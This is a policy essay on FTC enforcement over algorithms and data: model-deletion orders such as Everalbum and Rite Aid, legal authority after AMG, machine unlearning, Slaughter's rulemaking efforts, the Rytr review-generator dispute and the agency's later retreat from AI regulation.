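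Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop its own face recognition technology. It used some of the resulting technology in services it sold to businesses under the name Paravision, for purposes such as security and access control. It did not give those customers the photos.

The FTC charged Everalbum with two counts of deception, one over the help article and one over the broken promise to delete photos. The agency did not allege that training models on the photos was itself illegal. The order nevertheless required the company to delete its models, along with the photos from closed accounts and any face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) it had made without users' express consent.

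The order defines Affected Work Product, which Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) discusses, as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" that the company collected from Ever's users. The order exempts the embeddings of users who had consented, but it has no such exception for models, so Everalbum would have had to delete even a model that it had trained entirely on photos from consenting users.

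The phrase "in whole or in part" makes the remedy very broad. Suppose a company trains a model on a million photos, of which it licensed 990,000 and got 10,000 by deceiving people. Under the Everalbum wording, it must delete the whole model, though it obtained 99 percent of the data lawfully. It can keep the licensed photos and train a replacement. If retraining costs $2 million and the unlawfully obtained photos had added $50,000 to the model's value, the company loses 40 times what it gained. If it had instead obtained 990,000 of the photos by deception, it probably couldn't build a replacement, and it would lose roughly what it had gained from the deception.

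### Later orders

In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Lee (2025) counts at least nine more settlements with this remedy after Cambridge Analytica. The table shows five later deletion orders, plus the Alexa order, which people often group with them.

| Company | Alleged violation | What it had to delete | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without parents' consent | The data, and models built with it | $1.5 million |
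| Edmodo (2023) | Collected schoolchildren's data without valid consent | The data, and models built with it | $6 million, suspended because it could not pay |
| Ring (2023) | Let staff view customers' private videos and trained algorithms on them | Videos it had unlawfully reviewed, and models derived from them | $5.8 million |
| Alexa (2023) | Kept children's voice recordings and failed to honor deletion requests | Recordings and other data, but not existing models | $25 million |
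| Rite Aid (2023) | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as shoplifters | Images, and models derived from them | None |
| Avast (2024) | Sold browsing data while promising to protect users from tracking | The data, and algorithms derived from it | $16.5 million |

Amazon owned both Ring and Alexa and settled the two cases together, which may be why the two orders are confused. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* mentions algorithms only in connection with Ring. The Alexa order restricted Amazon's future training on the data it had to delete, a much smaller loss than having to delete a finished model.

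The FTC also used a version of the remedy against companies that sell location data. According to the FTC, in 2024 it ordered X-Mode to destroy its old location data and any products developed from it, unless the company got consumers' consent or made the data anonymous or non-sensitive. Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers over Sensitive Location Data* describes similar terms for Gravy Analytics. The commissioners approved the Gravy order 5–0 (FTC, 2025), so the remedy still had some Republican support in January 2025.

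No FTC order since that month is known to require a company to delete its models. The clearest sign of a change is the March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had broken its privacy promises by giving nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, an unrelated company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai used the photos to train face recognition models. The facts resemble those in the Everalbum case, but the settlement only bars OkCupid and its affiliate from misrepresenting their privacy practices.

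On the day the FTC announced it, Republican commissioner Mark Meador said deleting data and algorithms was "viewed as the more extreme measures," Hughes and Whitford reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026). He added that no option had been ruled out, but that a remedy has to solve the problem. A $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney did not require deletion either.

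Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the photos, which it had received in 2014. Clarifai told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that it had also deleted any models trained on them, even though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. It did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

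The agency still orders companies to delete data. In 2026 it gave an education technology provider 90 days to do so, according to Alston & Bird. It was more lenient with the location data broker Kochava that May, letting the company keep old data if it made them anonymous or non-sensitive (Proskauer, *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat*, 2026). In Notice & Comment's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, three former federal officials object that the order bans the sale of sensitive location data but not its use. Kochava could therefore still use such data to sort people into categories and decide which adverts or prices they see.

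### Whether the FTC has the authority

Slaughter and colleagues based the remedy on the FTC's power to order relief that is reasonably tailored to a violation. They cited a 1952 Supreme Court decision that lets the agency go beyond the "narrow lane" of past misconduct and "close all roads to the prohibited goal." That helps explain the Everalbum order. Neither count was about training, but people who believed face recognition was off had no reason to remove their photos, and Everalbum trained on those photos.

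Courts have barely tested this argument. Everalbum and the companies in the table all settled, and Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself. Companies often accept settlement terms that a judge might not impose, so even many such orders are weak evidence that the FTC could win one at trial.

The Supreme Court made the question harder on April 22, 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for a "permanent injunction." For decades, courts had also used the section to make defendants give up their profits or refund consumers. In this case, a lower court had used it to order the payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorize such monetary relief. They reasoned that an injunction mainly governs future conduct, and that Congress had provided for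 monetary relief in other sections, with conditions that the FTC could avoid by using Section 13(b).

Five days later, Slaughter asked a House subcommittee to restore the power, which the FTC said had returned $11.2 billion to consumers in the previous five years. The House passed a bill that July, but the Senate did not.

*AMG* does not forbid model deletion. A deletion order requires no payment and governs a company's future conduct, as injunctions normally do. The FTC also issued the Everalbum order in its own proceedings, under a part of the statute that the Court was not interpreting. But Slaughter justified deletion as disgorgement, which means taking away past gains, and the Court had just said that Section 13(b) was not written for that. A company fighting deletion in court could quote her comparison with ill-gotten money against the agency.

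The FTC would probably do better to argue that deletion prevents future harm, because a company continues to exploit the people it deceived each time it uses the model. This argument is convincing when most of the training data was obtained unlawfully, but much less so when only 1 percent was. *AMG* also made deletion more valuable to the agency by leaving it few other ways to hold a first-time violator accountable for deceiving people about their data.

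### Disproportion

In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues that the remedy is likely to be disproportionate and contrary to law in a range of important cases. His example is the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. The newspaper's articles are a small part of what OpenAI's models were trained on, but a strict "in part" rule would require deleting the models entirely. In a longer article, *The Deletion Remedy*, he suggests that courts weigh the company's culpability, the hardship deletion would cause, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

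Slaughter's views on deterrence suggest the reply that some excess is justified because many violators never get caught. But the right amount of excess depends on the chance of getting caught, while under the Everalbum wording the amount depends on the cost of retraining, which is unrelated. That cost could be enormous for a large general-purpose model. Wilf-Townsend is right about such models, but his objection is weaker for the fairly specialized ones the FTC has targeted so far.

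### Models that do harm in use

Lee distinguishes two remedies that go by the same name. Data-based deletion responds to wrongdoing in a model's development, usually unlawful data collection, and rests on the principle that nobody should profit from wrongdoing. Use-based deletion responds to harm a model causes in use, even if its developer built it lawfully, and is closer to a product recall.

Slaughter's rationale supports deleting a model only when its data was obtained unlawfully. It would not justify deleting the health care algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients, because that algorithm's data was not obtained illegally. Most of the harms she classified in 2021 come from how algorithms work or how companies use them, so her best-known remedy does little about them. Others wanted to extend the remedy, and Hutson and Winters (2022), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, examined its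 uses outside consumer protection law.

The Rite Aid order shows how the two can be confused. The pharmacy chain had used an outside company's face recognition system, and the alleged harm came from using it carelessly. The order covered models derived from the data that Rite Aid had collected or used in running the system, and the chain had to ask other companies that received the data to delete it and anything derived from it. As Lee points out, these models may not include the one that misidentified shoppers. The supplier could have trained that model earlier, on other data.

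Lee's broader objection is that many companies are involved in one AI system, so deleting a model can hurt innocent businesses that built products on it while the company that broke the law loses little. A regulator could reduce the harm to those businesses by giving them time to switch, much as manufacturers replace recalled parts. The second problem is harder to solve. For example, OkCupid broke its promises but Clarifai had the models, so OkCupid lost nothing when they were deleted.

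### Checking deletion and what survives it

The FTC relies largely on companies to confirm that they have deleted their models. Its order against Cambridge Analytica, for example, required the firm to state in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had carried out the deletion. Such assurances can be false. Kogan and a Cambridge Analytica affiliate had certified to Facebook that they had deleted the harvested data, but Phillips wrote that other people or companies still had it.

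Lying to the FTC is riskier than lying to Facebook, since perjury is a crime and violating an order can bring civil penalties. But the FTC has to discover the lie first, and someone can copy a model file in minutes. Singer and Goodyear note that the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, wanted the FTC to make Everalbum's compliance reports public. Outsiders could then have looked for inconsistencies in the reports, but they still couldn't have searched for hidden copies of the models.

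Even a company that honestly deletes a model keeps the money and customers the model brought in, and its engineers remember which designs worked. They may also have used the old model's outputs to train a new one. The "in part" wording arguably covers a successor trained this way, but it would be difficult to prove that the company had trained it on those outputs.

Everalbum may have lost very little. It had closed the Ever app in August 2020, and when the settlement became public, a representative said that Paravision's current model used no data from Ever's users. The company could therefore delete its old models and keep selling the new one. The investigation may have pushed it to retrain, in which case the threat of deletion had some effect before the order existed. Deletion could not recover what Paravision had already earned, and the FTC had no power to seek a penalty for a first offense.

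### Machine unlearning as an alternative

The legal scholar Tiffany Li calls the imprint that data leaves in a model its "algorithmic shadow," which remains after a company deletes the data. Machine unlearning is meant to remove that imprint without retraining the model from scratch. If it worked reliably, a court could order it instead of deletion of the model, and the remedy would be much less disproportionate.

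Some methods are exact, but the developer has to plan for them. In the invented example, the company could split its million photos into 20 equal groups, train a separate small model on each, and combine their answers. If all 10,000 unlawful photos were in one group, the company would need to retrain only that group's model, using about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. The new system would contain nothing learned from those photos. However, splitting the data can make the system less accurate, and a company can't use this method on a model it has already trained on all the data at once.

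Approximate methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. They need less computation but are much less trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues tested several on language models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge that was supposed to be removed. When the researchers stored the models' numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 percent. The methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and a regulator who tested the model only before this compression would have missed it.

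An agency could reasonably accept exact unlearning, since it means deleting and retraining the affected part of the model. Accepting an approximate method would mean trusting the company's tests. Unlearning would also remove only what the unlawful data added to the model, which Slaughter would probably have considered too little to deter anyone. The Everalbum wording does not allow unlearning, because a model that a company developed partly with the data still counts as Affected Work Product after the company alters it.

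## Rules, market studies and votes on AI cases

A deletion order comes after the harm and binds only the company that signed it, so Slaughter wanted the FTC to write rules as well as bring cases. A Section 18 rule covers a whole industry in advance, and a company that breaks one can owe civil penalties even for a first offense. Khan (2022) added in *FTC Chair Lina Khan Speaks on Data Security Rulemaking* that penalties from the first violation would remove lawbreakers' advantage over honest competitors.

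A rule can't ban anything that Section 5 doesn't already ban. Slaughter and colleagues said a rule is useful because companies learn what is illegal before anyone is harmed. Much of the opposition to her plans arose because "unfair" is vague, and an agency that defines it for an entire industry is settling questions that courts might have answered differently.

### The Section 18 procedure

Most federal agencies publish a proposed rule, take comments and issue a final version. Congress gave the FTC a longer route in 1975 and lengthened it in 1980:

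1. The FTC publishes an advance notice describing the problem, invites comments and informs its oversight committees in Congress.
2. It publishes a proposed rule, again informing the committees. It must have reason to believe that the practices are prevalent, either because it has issued orders against them or because other information shows a widespread pattern.
3. It holds an informal hearing if important facts are in dispute.
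4. It publishes the final rule with an explanation and an analysis of costs and benefits.

The FTC's rule on hidden fees shows how long rulemaking takes. According to the agency's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025), it issued the advance notice in November 2022 and the proposal a year later, held a hearing with 17 participants in April 2024, and published the final rule in January 2025. The process took 26 months, and the final rule covered only live-event tickets and short-term lodging, while the proposal had covered fees for goods and services in general.

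Slaughter thought the procedure had an undeserved reputation for being unusable. The FTC started more than a dozen rules within five years of the 1975 law, then largely gave up. As acting chair, she set up a rulemaking group in the general counsel's office in March 2021. When the FTC announced the group, it said that individual divisions had managed their own rules until then, and that most of the work was periodic review of old ones. It also mentioned the risk that the Supreme Court would curtail refunds under Section 13(b), which the Court did four weeks later.

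On July 1, the commissioners, now led by Khan, voted 3–2 to drop rulemaking steps that the agency had imposed on itself. The chair or someone the chair picks would preside over rulemakings instead of the chief administrative law judge, and the staff would no longer have to publish a report on the evidence for comment. In the FTC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding the Adoption of Revised Section 18 Rulemaking* (2021), the majority blamed such requirements for the belief that Section 18 is too difficult to use. Wilson and Phillips, the two Republicans, replied that Congress had added procedures in 1980 because of a backlash against the agency's sweeping rules.

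The Republicans had a point about the presiding officer, since a chair who wants a rule now chooses that officer. But the changes mattered less than either side suggested. They left every statutory step in place and mostly affected the later stages, which the rule Slaughter cared about most never reached.

Courts have also strictly enforced the steps that remain. In January 2025 an appeals court threw out an FTC rule on car dealers because the agency had skipped an advance notice that its own rules required. In July 2025 another court threw out a rule on subscriptions because the agency had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits.

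### Data abuses and data minimization

In *Disputing the Dogmas of Surveillance Advertising*, a speech to the advertising industry's self-regulatory body on October 1, 2021, Slaughter (2021) explained what she wanted a rule to do. She asked her audience to talk about "data abuses" instead of "privacy." If the problem is that companies share personal information without consent, the obvious solution is to ask for consent more often, but that does nothing about discrimination, misinformation, the surveillance of workers or harm to competition. She traced these harms to the same indiscriminate collection of data.

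Slaughter doubted that consent worked even for privacy. By one widely cited estimate, reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take 76 working days. People who do read them can only accept the terms or go without the service, and much of the trade in data is between companies they have never dealt with. In April 2021 the FTC had also held a workshop on dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make.

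Slaughter's example was the app Brightest Flashlight, which sent users' locations to advertising networks. The FTC charged the developer in 2013 with failing to disclose this. She thought disclosing it in the terms of service would have made little difference, because hardly anyone would have noticed.

Data minimization avoids the question of consent by letting a company collect only the data it needs for the service a person asked for, and use it only to provide that service. A flashlight app would get no location data. A food delivery app would get an address but could not use it to build a profile for advertisers. Slaughter compared this to the limits on intelligence agencies, which she had worked on in the Senate, though she admitted that those limits had not lived up to their promise. She also pointed out that the government can't obtain data that no company collected.

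She called these "bright-line" rules. The line is clear for a flashlight app but much harder to draw for a social network, which can argue that people asked for a personalized feed and that it needs their browsing history to provide one. A minimization rule would have to specify who decides what the service is, and she did not address that in the speech.

Slaughter said minimization would not ban surveillance advertising outright but would "effectively disable it," because advertising networks could no longer build detailed profiles. She did not object to free services funded by ads, and thought contextual advertising could support them. She cited a 2019 study that found behavioral advertising raised publishers' revenue by only about 4 percent. She also cited reports that the *New York Times* had stopped behavioral advertising on its European pages without losing revenue, though she warned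 against generalizing from such a famous newspaper.

This seems to conflict with her YouTube dissent two years earlier, which relied on the claim that channel owners would lose a lot of money if they turned off behavioral advertising. The two positions are compatible if the loss depends on whether competitors can still use it. An advertiser who can't target viewers on one channel will move to another that allows it, which isn't possible if no channel offers targeting. Slaughter argued similarly in the speech that studies of a market where only some advertisers use tracking can't reliably show what would happen if none did. But that applies to the 4 percent figure too, so the cost of a general ban was largely unknown.

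Her vocabulary was also contentious. According to AdExchanger's *FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak Decries The Term Surveillance Advertising*, Holyoak later complained that the term "surveillance advertising" showed a degree of prejudgment about difficult questions.

### The commercial surveillance notice

On August 11, 2022, the commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines to issue an advance notice on "commercial surveillance and data security." It asked 95 questions in 11 subject areas, according to Nextgov's *FTC Considering New Data Privacy Regulations* (2022), and its topics included children, biometric data, consent and biased algorithms. It defined consumers to include workers and businesses. The Congressional Research Service's *FTC Considers Adopting Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rules* (2022) explains that the agency had until then mostly regulated data privacy case by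 case.

"Case-by-case enforcement has not systemically deterred unlawful behavior in this market," Slaughter wrote in her statement. Congress was then considering a bipartisan privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, and critics wanted the FTC to wait for it. Slaughter answered that the bill might not pass and that the agency should start gathering evidence at once because rules take so long to make. Bedoya promised that if the bill became law, he would not vote for any rule that overlapped with it. The bill never got a vote on the House floor.

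*FTC Launches Commercial Surveillance Rulemaking* (Gans and Hausknecht, 2022), a critical account of the notice, summarizes both Republican dissents. Wilson wanted to leave the matter to Congress. She also thought the notice extended to practices the FTC had never challenged, and did not trust Khan to keep a rule within the agency's jurisdiction. Phillips objected that the notice's questions were so broad that it gave nobody "notice of anything." He argued that past cases about very different businesses could not show that any one practice was prevalent, and that Congress had never made the FTC a civil rights enforcer.

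Gans and Hausknecht also warned about the courts. Six weeks earlier, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court had required clear authorization from Congress for rules of vast economic and political significance. A rule changing the data practices of most American companies would have been an obvious target for a challenge on those grounds.

Phillips's complaint about vagueness is weak against an advance notice, which an agency uses to ask questions before it has settled on answers. His point about prevalence is stronger, because the FTC would have needed evidence that each practice it wanted to restrict was prevalent. It could have cited a run of similar cases to support a narrow rule on, say, the sale of location data, but not to support a general duty to minimize data.

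The notice received more than 10,000 comments, but the FTC never published a proposed rule. When Trump picked Ferguson as chairman, experts expected him to abandon the effort because he thought Congress should set privacy rules, according to The Record's *Trump FTC pick seen as mixed bag for data privacy enforcement*. The agency still listed it as a "potential" rule in September 2025. *From Privacy to the Data Economy* (Angel, 2026) says the effort appears defunct.

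The notice's breadth appealed to Slaughter but probably made it hard to turn into a proposal. The change of administration doesn't fully explain why no proposal followed, since Khan's majority had 29 months between the notice and Trump's inauguration, longer than the fees rule took from start to finish.

Angel still considers the notice an important sign of how the agency's thinking changed. She reviewed 112 FTC documents from May 2018 to January 2025 and concluded that the main ideas behind it began with Slaughter in 2019, before Khan arrived. Khan and two of her former officials had presented the shift as a product of the Biden years. Official documents are good evidence of who said something first, but they can't show whether Slaughter persuaded the others or they reached the same view independently.

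### Studies of AI partnerships and surveillance pricing

Section 6(b) studies suit markets that the FTC does not yet understand. Slaughter and colleagues urged the agency to use them to examine algorithms and to hire more technologists to carry them out.

The FTC opened a market study on January 25, 2024, the day of its Tech Summit on AI, where Slaughter spoke. It ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, a total of more than $20 billion.

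The staff report of January 2025 found that, depending on the deal, the cloud companies had received not only shares but also a portion of the developer's revenue, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control, and access to confidential technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that these terms could make it costly for a developer to switch providers and harder for other companies to get computing power and engineers. The report did not conclude that any partnership was illegal. All five commissioners voted to release it, though Ferguson and Holyoak dissented from part of it.

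The other study examined surveillance pricing, or personalized pricing based on people's data. In July 2024 the FTC sent orders to eight companies: Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach, Task Software and PROS. Most sell pricing advice or software to retailers, so the FTC could learn about many retailers from a few suppliers.

The first findings came out on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration. Retailers frequently used personal information such as location and browsing history to tailor prices, and the tools could also track mouse movements and items left in online shopping carts. The suppliers had at least 250 clients. In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, the software identifies a shopper as a new parent and shows more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the results.

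Slaughter and the other Democrats outvoted Ferguson and Holyoak 3–2 to release these findings. The Republicans had supported opening the study, but objected that the majority was rushing out results before the staff had finished. The findings described what the tools can do, but did not estimate how often shoppers pay more because of them or how much more.

The FTC had asked the public for evidence when it released the findings. Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025) reports that Ferguson closed the request less than a week later. Bedoya accused him of quietly removing the public's chance to comment, according to MediaPost's *New FTC Chair Cancels Comments On 'Surveillance Pricing'*. Closing the request was an odd response if the problem with the findings was that they were incomplete.

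### The dispute over Rytr

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases as part of Operation AI Comply. Four had bipartisan support. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer" without checking that its work was as good as a human lawyer's, and that Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine promised that AI would help people make easy money from online shops. All five commissioners also backed a case that December against IntelliVision, which had claimed that its face recognition software had no racial or gender bias. These cases all concerned allegedly false or unsupported claims, so the commissioners could support them without agreeing about AI.

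The commissioners split 3–2 over the fifth company, Rytr, with Slaughter in the majority. Rytr sold a writing assistant with dozens of functions, one of which wrote customer reviews. A user entered a few words and chose a tone, and the software produced a review with specific details that the user had not supplied. If someone typed only "dog shampoo," the software might write that the dog stopped scratching within a week, which would be false for almost anyone who posted it unedited. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

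The FTC argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive, not that it had lied to its own customers. It also argued that offering the service was unfair because it could flood the market with fake reviews. According to Broadband Breakfast, the complaint called this the feature's "likely only use." Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any service for generating reviews.

Ferguson and Holyoak dissented, pointing out that the complaint did not identify any fake review that anyone had posted. An honest customer could use the software for a first draft and correct the details. Earlier cases about supplying the means to deceive had involved material that was itself misleading, or suppliers who knew what their customers were doing. Ferguson argued that punishing a general-purpose tool because someone might misuse it would turn honest developers into lawbreakers. Holyoak added that the majority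 had not shown substantial injury and had ignored the benefits to people who find writing difficult.

The majority answered that the feature existed only to write reviews and that it made up the facts readers of reviews want to know. The order left Rytr's other functions alone, so it did not ban AI writing tools in general.

Both sides agreed that fake reviews are illegal, and a month earlier all five commissioners had approved a Section 18 rule against them that covers reviews written by AI. They disagreed about what the FTC must prove against a company whose tool can write such reviews. The majority's best evidence was that some users had generated tens of thousands of reviews, far more than anyone could need for genuine purchases. But that evidence is a stronger case for acting against those users, or against Rytr if it knew about them, than for banning the feature for everyone. The FTC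 could have required Rytr to limit the number of reviews per user and stop the tool from inventing details. That would have dealt with the obvious abuse while still letting honest customers use the tool to draft reviews.

The dissenters' view prevailed on December 22, 2025, when Ferguson and Meador, by then the only commissioners, set the order aside (Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025)). They found that the facts alleged in the complaint did not violate Section 5, and said it is wrong to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025)). They also found that the order did nothing for consumers and unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the FTC's first action under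 Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the agency to review all its past orders for such burdens.

### AI policy since her removal

The FTC has turned against new rules on AI. Chris Mufarrige, its head of consumer protection, said in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its planned rules (National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026)). The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) describes the agency as a "cop on the beat" that enforces laws instead of making them. It also says the FTC is rescinding a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, partly because companies might hold back for fear of claims that their technology has a disparate impact.

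The agency has kept the part of its AI work that both parties supported. It still sues companies over false claims about AI, and in 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised an AI detector as 98 percent accurate when tests found it was 53 percent accurate. In September 2025 it again used Section 6(b), ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The fees rule remains in force, and the agency is considering a similar rule for rental housing.

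On pricing, the FTC has moved from studying the market to investigating individual companies. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the agency was investigating Instacart, a grocery delivery company, over software that showed customers different prices for the same item. Instacart ended the price tests within days. An investigation can stop one company quickly, but others still have to guess what is legal, which was Slaughter's original argument for rules.

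The agency has been bolder about state laws. Slaughter and colleagues had welcomed state experiments and called the states "the great laboratories of democracy." In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI developers to alter truthful outputs. The agency published its policy statement days after the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to Branch's *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the agency asserted that Section 5 could preempt some state AI laws but conceded that the FTC Act has no express preemption provision.

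Without such a provision, the FTC would have to persuade a court that a particular state law conflicts with the federal one, for instance because a company can't obey both. That is hard to do with a statute as general as Section 5. The FTC would also be asking the court to settle a large question about AI that Congress never addressed, using a few broad words from 1914 and 1938. Republican commissioners had accused Slaughter of doing much the same with commercial surveillance.
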